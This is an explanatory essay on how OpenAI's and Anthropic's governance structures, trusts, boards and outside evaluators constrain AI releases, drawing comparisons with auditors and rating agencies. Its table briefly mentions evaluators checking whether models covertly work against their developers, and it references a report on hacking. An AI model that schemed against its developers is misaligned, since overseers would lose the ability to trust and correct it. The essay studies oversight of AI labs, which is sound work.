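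The PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters, whereas ordinary PBC law would let them balance it against profit. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is easier to use than the one the board had in 2023, because the committee can stop one release without dismissing anybody. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

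Overlap between the two boards weakens these powers. When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, served only on its board. Directors on both boards must take yearly training in their duties from the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's one serious attempt to overrule the company's leader was reversed after five days.

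### Who can change the new terms

California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. But many of the arrangements it describes can change while it remains in force.

| Arrangement | Who can change it | What California is owed |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's control through Class N shares | The Foundation's board, which may give the shares up | 21 days' notice of a change of control |
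| The PBC's mission | The PBC, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| The safety committee's power to halt releases | The Foundation's board | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| The contract that makes the PBC obey the committee | The PBC and the Foundation together | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety | The PBC's board and shareholders, perhaps with the Foundation's approval | No specific notice |
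| The principles in the 2018 charter | OpenAI | No specific notice |

Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, but neither state obtained an explicit veto. An attorney general who objected to a change would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission. California can hire experts to examine a proposed change at the Foundation's expense.

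The safety rule, which requires directors to consider only the mission, may be easier to change than it looks. The Foundation must approve changes to the article of the PBC's certificate that states its mission, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether the safety rule is in that article. The Foundation could still replace directors who proposed to delete the rule. Directors who want to release a model may also avoid the rule by classifying the decision as commercial.

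Delaware's terms have the PBC use the principles in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and California's require the PBC to publish the charter, but both identify it by an address on OpenAI's own website. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI is still bound by the charter's promise to assist a safer rival, which its newer principles omit. An attorney general could ask which text applies, but would still have to show that a rival met the promise's vague conditions.

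### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, more than half of it before he left the board. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and later added Microsoft as a defendant, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

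In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in private notes, now in the court record, that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. But Gonzalez Rogers also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In March 2025 she refused to block the conversion while the case continued, calling it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports.

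OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to enforce such a trust. In January 2026 the judge disagreed. California's courts once left enforcement to the attorney general, but since 1964 they have also let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue, partly because attorneys general can't watch every charity. The judge followed a widely used summary of American trust law that counts the person who created a trust as having such an interest. Giving some of the money through intermediary funds didn't disqualify Musk.

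Fortune (2026) reported that two claims by Musk went to trial in April 2026: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly at his expense. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict that day. Musk had three years to bring the first claim and two to bring the second, so he had to show that they arose after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively.

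Musk said he did not grasp the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him the draft terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The judge said in court that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

Because the claims were late, the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Under the verdict form, they skipped that question, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Musk promised to appeal. The day after the verdict, he asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal before the court finished the rest of the case, which concerns competition law. By mid-August 2026 the judge had not granted one, Musk had not filed an appeal, and a mediator was trying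 to settle the whole dispute. The appeal that IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes is in a separate case about trade secrets.

The time limit for suing is the most troubling part for anyone who wants a nonprofit's promises to last. It works well enough for a breach that happens on one day, but OpenAI changed in steps over six years. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, and one who waits until the harm is obvious may be too late, as the *Moelis* shareholder was. The ruling that donors can sue at all also came from a single trial judge, and no appeal court has reviewed it.

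Musk was also an unusual enforcer. Few donors could pay for such a case, and because he had founded a rival, xAI, in 2023, OpenAI could plausibly tell the jury that he was trying to damage a competitor. The remaining enforcers are the attorneys general, who don't face that suspicion.

### Plans for a stock-market listing

In June 2026 OpenAI said it had filed confidentially to go public but had not decided when (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Brockman has since said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, citing Reuters).

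A stock market listing would not in itself weaken the Foundation, which would still choose the directors through its Class N shares. But it would put a daily price on the Foundation's control. If investors would pay 10 per cent more for a company without a controlling nonprofit, then at OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a holder of a quarter of the shares would gain about $21 billion by giving up control. The Foundation's directors could sincerely believe that humanity would benefit more from the $21 billion than from the Foundation's control. If they decided to give up control, California's attorney general would have 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

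## Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that other people could change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, whereas the OpenAI Foundation keeps control of its company until its own directors give it up. How far the trust can hold Anthropic to a promise depends on which people can override it and how many of them would have to agree.

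### The 2023 design

In 2023 Anthropic created a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. The shares carry almost no claim on profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic announced five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust is a purpose trust with the same purpose as Anthropic, so the trustees must balance profit against the company's public mission.

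Under the plan Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The company's certificate of incorporation set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly enough that the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. But the company did not announce until April 2026 that the trust's appointees made up most of the board, and one of them left the next month.

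The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect most of the board, since after that the trustees would have been seeking consent from directors they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

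### How large a majority?

Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. In June 2024 the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published the figures in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could amend the provisions on the trust through either of two votes.

| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
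|---|---|---|
| Group by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| All voting stock together, except Class T | 75% | 85% |

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, and Anthropic sold its Series A shares in 2021. The group-by-group vote gave the founders a veto. In the combined vote, any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes could block a change after November 2025. Investors could not have ended the trust without the founders if the founders held 20 per cent, but if they held only 10 per cent, everyone else acting together could have ended it even if both the founders and the trustees objected. Stein-Perlman could not work out which case was closer to the truth, because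 public records don't show who holds the voting shares.

The certificate also required 75 per cent of the board to approve such an amendment. On a board of five, that means four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to agree. The trustees could replace a director who seemed likely to do so. Stein-Perlman thought that once the trust had elected its three directors, this would protect it well against changes to the certificate.

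He was more worried about the trust agreement, which governs the trustees and which Anthropic has not published. Morley and colleagues say that the agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the trust and the company share one set of amendment procedures. If so, the certificate's thresholds probably apply to the agreement too. But Morley and colleagues describe a route that needs only shareholders' votes, while the certificate also requires the board's approval.

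Stein-Perlman first suspected that the company and long-standing shareholders could use their power to enforce the trust to control the trustees. In a later comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he said someone independent had told him that this power was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. He also tentatively came to think that the voting thresholds were reasonable.

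By October 2026 Anthropic had amended the certificate, which no longer let other shareholders override the trust, according to the LessWrong user loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Loops inferred that any power to end the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished agreement. If so, outsiders could no longer find the most important rule, even by requesting the certificate from Delaware.

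### Five classes of shares

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
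| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Class F consists of a single share, which always carries slightly more votes than all the Class A shares together. Like a golden share, it keeps its power however many shares Anthropic sells. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express, and a majority decides how to vote the share, so four founders can decide any general vote of shareholders.

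The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, either. At the end of September 2026 they together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. That was roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic, which had about 18 billion shares, judging by its valuation when it listed. They have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company, but they could still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. However, a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

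The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Class F and Class A shareholders vote together on the other three, which in practice lets the founders choose all three. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of these seats. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, but investors no longer have a guaranteed seat.

The trust elects four directors, a majority of one, and Zvi Mowshowitz describes one of those seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust could not fill that seat freely, it would have no majority without a director whom somebody else had helped to choose. One place where the founders might exert influence is the board's nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board. According to a Reuters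 report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Anthropic has since gone public with this structure. On 18 November 2026 it priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had projected that month (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The banks that managed the sale could buy up to 147 million more. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The buyers own about 5 per cent of the company.

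### The trust wants to remove the chief executive

If the trustees concluded that Amodei was about to release a model that the company had promised to hold back, they could not dismiss him themselves. According to NDTV Profit, the trust's authority works through the board. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to vote for his dismissal, or replace any who refused with others who would. If all seven directors voted, those four votes would be enough, and the trustees would not need any shareholder's support.

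The trust has a board majority only when all four of its seats are filled. One was empty in early October, which left three of its directors and three others. Under the certificate in force then, the chief executive broke ties. If Anthropic kept that rule, a chief executive could in principle break a tie over his own dismissal, although he would have an obvious conflict of interest and a court might not accept the result. The trustees can avoid this by filling the empty seat before they act.

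If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he would still be a director, because the founders' share fills that seat. Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are guilty of something that counts as "cause", according to The Straits Times. Unless one of these conditions applied, he would also keep his vote on the Class F share. Anthropic's trustees would face a chief executive whose closest colleagues hold a majority of the general votes, whereas the staff and investors who supported OpenAI's chief executive had no legal power over its board.

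### Investors want to end the trust

Suppose the trust's directors keep a profitable model off the market for a year, and investors want to remove the trust. Public investors would lose even if they all voted together, because Class A as a whole has only 49.9 per cent of the general votes and the founders hold part of that. Amazon and Google couldn't help with their Class N shares. If they sold those shares to unrelated buyers, the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes, but Class A's total would stay at 49.9 per cent.

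Investors could not override the trust by winning a general vote, because the Class T directors answer only to the trust. They would need whatever special majority the trust agreement sets. Without the founders, they could not meet any threshold above 49.9 per cent of the general votes, including the old 85 per cent rule if it applied to the new shares. Investors therefore can't end the trust by themselves unless the agreement gives Class A a separate power to do so, which would be strange in a structure that otherwise limits Class A's influence so heavily.

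According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus warns investors that the structure could make an unwanted takeover or the removal of directors harder, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

Investors have two indirect ways to apply pressure. Long-standing shareholders with enough stock could sue the trustees for breaking the trust's rules, perhaps by arguing that they had ignored profit, which the trust's purpose requires them to weigh. This would probably be hard to prove, and winning would correct the trustees' conduct without ending the trust. Investors can also sell their shares. A falling price would make the staff's and founders' stock worth less, which might persuade them to act against the trust. It would put less pressure on the company itself, which has plenty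 of cash.

### Founders and staff want to override it

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders can't do it with their 50.1 per cent alone. An ordinary charter amendment has to start with the board, most of which the trust elects, and an amendment that harmed Class T's special rights would also need the trust's vote. The founders could avoid both requirements only through a special term like the 2023 failsafe.

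Class E shares seem to be part of a rule for overriding the trust. They give employees a vote on a few matters but no share in profits. Since the founders already win every general vote, these extra votes make most sense if the founders can't settle those matters by themselves, and overriding the trust is the most obvious candidate. Mowshowitz adds that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that Class E expires when Class F does. These details suggest that Anthropic has moved the power to override the trust from its investors to insiders whom it considers committed to its mission.

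This is the most likely reading, but the cover of the prospectus doesn't specify which matters Class E votes on, and neither it nor Reuters' reports give the majority needed for an override. If half the Class E votes were enough, a popular chief executive could probably win them in a dispute with the trustees. Even a threshold of 85 per cent might not stop him, since about 91 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023. Anthropic's employees might divide differently, particularly over a dangerous model, and those who have pledged the most to charity would have the most votes.

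The board could also block an override. The 2024 certificate required 75 per cent of the directors to approve any change to the trust's provisions. On a board of seven, this means six votes, including at least three of the four directors chosen by the trust. If that rule still applies to an override, the trustees can defeat one by choosing directors who will vote against it, and Mowshowitz's reading would be wrong in practice. If the founders and staff can amend the trust agreement without the board, the rule gives the trustees no protection. The public can't tell which is true unless Anthropic publishes the agreement.

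If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects Anthropic's promises much better against investors than against the company's own leaders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The trust could replace him if he broke that promise. But if most of the founders and enough of the staff agreed with him, they could take away the trust's powers in response. Trustees who expected this might never try to replace him, and outsiders would then see no sign of a conflict.

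The trust could still restrain a divided company. If four founders wanted to release a model but the other three and many employees objected, the four could direct the Class F share but might not win enough staff votes to overrule the trust. The trust could then dismiss the chief executive. Even a successful override would take time and would be hard to keep quiet at a listed company. The founders would have to explain to thousands of employees why they wanted help disabling a safety body, and some of those employees might tell the press or a regulator.

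### When the founders leave

According to The Straits Times, the Class F share starts to lose its power when two or fewer of the founders "or their successors" remain, and a transition period follows. Without successors, five of the seven founders would have to leave first. If founders can pass on their places, the share might keep its power even after all seven have gone.

Once Class F ends, the Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose, and the employees' Class E votes will end too. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, because the founders and staff will no longer be able to overrule it and it will still elect the other four directors. This will hold only if the trust agreement does not return the old failsafe to ordinary shareholders.

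On these terms, the trust binds the founders' successors more tightly than it binds the founders, as Elster would have expected. This is a weakness if the most dangerous decisions about AI come in the next few years, when the founders will probably still be in charge.

Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the trust loses its Class T share. According to KSL, the filing says that such plans preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions alone would not constrain directors much, because PBC law leaves directors so much discretion.

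After Class F ends, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, which is a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. With seven directors, the groups would presumably have two, two and three members. While the trust still elects four directors, a hostile buyer could win only three seats anyway. If the trust had lost its share and the new holder didn't cooperate with the buyer, the buyer would need to win two yearly elections to replace a majority of the board. This would delay a takeover by about a year but not prevent it.

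## Can the outsiders who enforce a firm's promise stay independent of it?

Anthropic's trustees can restrain the company only if they are willing to oppose its leaders. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation's directors and of the outside researchers who test both firms' models. An enforcer can keep all its legal powers but stop using them because it has come to serve the firm it should hold to account. Economists and political scientists call this capture.

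Firms usually capture their enforcers without bribes. A firm gains influence over an enforcer if it chooses the enforcer's members, pays them, decides what they see or can end their appointments. Members may also hope to work for the firm later, or spend so much time with its staff that they adopt the staff's view of the subject. Researchers have measured several of these influences in other industries, which have relied on outside enforcers for much longer than AI firms have.

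### Choosing and paying the inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an annual environmental audit. The factory used to choose its auditor and negotiate and pay the fee, and the auditor then reported to the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly select about half of 473 factories and change these terms for them. Each selected factory got its auditor by lottery, and a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

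Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups and reported more honestly on the ones the regulator had assigned to them, so the difference did not come only from hiring better people.

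The factories with the new terms also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut them most. The factories had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator could close them. AI evaluators report to the firm and sometimes to the public, and no American regulator has comparable power to act on what they find.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the lottery would have achieved alone. A reform in Italy came closer to testing that. Italian mayors used to help choose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. Under a 2011 law, the state began drawing auditors by lot as the old contracts expired, which happened at different times in different towns. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Silvia Vannutelli (2022) compared towns before and after the change and found that it raised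 their budget surpluses by about 9 per cent and their debt repayments by about 8 per cent.

Who pays an inspector matters even when the inspector has a reputation to protect. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed. A change in the economy can't explain this, since it would have affected both agencies' ratings.

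S&P's higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because its earlier ones might have been too harsh. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds on which it could expect larger fees, or whose quality was lower. Those are the bonds where the borrower's money would tempt the agency most, or where a flattering rating would help the borrower most.

The prospect of repeat business, which Klein and Leffler argue keeps sellers honest with their customers, works against honesty in an inspector, because the inspector has to please the firm it inspects to be hired again. Investors can stop trusting a lenient credit rating agency, but they no longer pay its fees.

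AI firms currently choose their own evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories did, and experts are concerned that this could weaken the evaluators' independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

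Accounting has already faced this problem. Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million from donors in six months. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give it access to their models and the computing credits to test them. METR could do little of its work without these, so a firm could still put pressure on it by threatening to withdraw them.

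### The evaluators inside the labs

Both kinds of dependence affect the embedded evaluators whom Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised in September 2026. These are outside researchers who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. The table shows what their firms had arranged by late November, according to Reuters and Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
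| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Lasts four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
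| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR is most embedded at Anthropic, where six of its employees have company laptops, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

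Reuters describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic decides who moves up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio an incentive to please Anthropic, though perhaps nobody intended it.

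OpenAI's agreements are shorter and narrower. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but few evaluators could be expected to ignore an offer that large. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

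### Controlling what the enforcer sees

A firm can give up control of an enforcer's pay but keep control of the information the enforcer receives. The best-documented example is Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

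In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays for the Oversight Board. Meta can't take the money back or dismiss a member. It expected the money to last about six years, at about $22 million a year, and it added $150 million in 2022. Paying out $22 million a year indefinitely from a 4 per cent return would require a fund of $550 million. The two contributions total $280 million, so the Board's survival still depends on Meta's willingness to pay again.

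Meta also defines which of its decisions the Board may review, and it holds most of the evidence. In 2021, when the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, it sent the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Facebook also gave a misleading answer about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. It said the system affected only a small number of decisions, but leaked documents later showed that it covered millions of users. The Board learned this from the press and said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

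The Oversight Board's experience suggests that a secure budget does not make up for weak information rights. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could still overrule Meta on individual posts, but the change affected far more posts than it could review.

Outside evaluators of AI labs face the same difficulty. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This arrangement protects OpenAI from gossip, but it lets the company withhold confirmation of the claims that are hardest to prove from documents, such as an employee's account of why managers overruled a warning.

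Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's report on the hacking of Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but employees who believe Balesni will be less candid with the next evaluator, even if the contract allows them to speak freely. METR has proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff in private.

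Anthropic's trustees have broader rights on paper. Morley and colleagues say that they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidentiality or avoiding an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees must also receive advance notice of certain actions, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model.

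Trustees benefit from a right to request information only if they know what to request. Trustees with other jobs would have little reason to ask about an internal test they had never heard of, while the company's managers know about all the tests. METR's staff at Anthropic could help inform the trustees if they reported to them as well as to the company. In April 2026 the trustees gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which is a step in that direction.

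The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but it must first learn that something is wrong. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee relies on those assessments, it will find it hard to contradict them.

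### Ending an appointment

In 2000 Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. The board fought Unilever for years, including in court over political statements that it accused the company of blocking. In December 2025 the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited board members to nine years' service, which disqualified the chair and two others. Magnum presented the limit as good governance, and many organisations have one, but it removed the board's most prominent critic of the company.

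The law professor Jesse Fried draws the comparison with OpenAI in Fortune (2026). He concedes that the Foundation's current directors probably won't do "anything crazy" soon, but argues that the structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial. In his view, the current directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors. Fortune reports that Altman selected the current board.

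Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director. Like Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, he is not a director of the company, though he attends its board as a nonvoting observer. Together they meet the minimum of two such directors that OpenAI had promised, but the directors who sit on both boards can still outvote them.

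Anthropic took more care to separate its trustees from the company. It says they own no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but the company's lawyers have not described any formal veto.

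Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that by July 2026 only one of the original five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving. Three people chosen by the trustees served with him, and the fifth seat was empty. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, reports that two trustees had left by then without being replaced. Vacancies can weaken a trust even if nobody captures it, because four trustees can split evenly and a trust that has not filled a board seat can lose its majority on the board.

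Each trustee serves for one year and then needs the other trustees' votes to continue. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a way for trustees to evaluate one another often. It also puts a trustee who wants to confront the company at risk of losing the job within months if a majority of the other trustees would rather avoid conflict.

The directors the trustees elect are open to influence too. The trust elects three of them freely, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted summary of a Canadian television report. It says the founders will probably control that committee. If so, they could protect a fourth director who sided with them in a dispute. Loops notes that the trust is party to an unpublished voting agreement,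 which may limit whom it can appoint.

The company and its long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees, which also creates a bias. According to the Harvard chapter, shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money, but presumably won't sue lax ones who allow a dangerous and profitable strategy. A trustee who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has a reason to be lenient.

### Future jobs and shared opinions

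*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, across 284 cases about misleading accounts. The results mostly supported the view that lawyers who later took private jobs had been tougher, perhaps because a reputation for winning cases made them more employable. This runs against the common assumption that officials who hope to join an industry will go easy on it.

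Credit analysts behaved less well. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings before they moved. The two findings are compatible because the lawyers usually went to law firms that wanted formidable litigators, whereas these analysts went to companies whose ratings they had been setting.

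An AI evaluator's situation looks more like the analyst's. A researcher who can find hidden flaws in a frontier model has few possible employers, and the best-paying are the labs whose models she examines. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work at METR, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, came from DeepMind and OpenAI. They bring knowledge that METR could hardly get elsewhere. The greater risk is that evaluators leave for the labs, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a lab she has assessed would reduce it.

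Christiano's career shows how small the field is. He worked at OpenAI, then founded the research centre from which METR grew. He became one of Anthropic's first trustees and now helps oversee OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these ties made him lenient, and OpenAI may have wanted him because he understands the risks. But when the same few people start the evaluation groups, advise the labs and sit on their oversight bodies, a mistake they all share may go unchallenged.

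Outsiders may lose their independence by sharing a firm's beliefs, such as the belief that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety work. Anthropic's leaders hold this belief, and it played a part in the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. A trustee or evaluator who shares it will see a long pause as dangerous in itself, and may approve a risky release in good faith. Conflict-of-interest rules would not detect this, because it doesn't require a payment or job offer. The belief might also be correct, which makes it hard to say when agreement amounts to capture.

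David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some of METR's donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk. Several of Anthropic's first trustees also had links to the movement. Such ties can make an enforcer less credible even if its reports are accurate.

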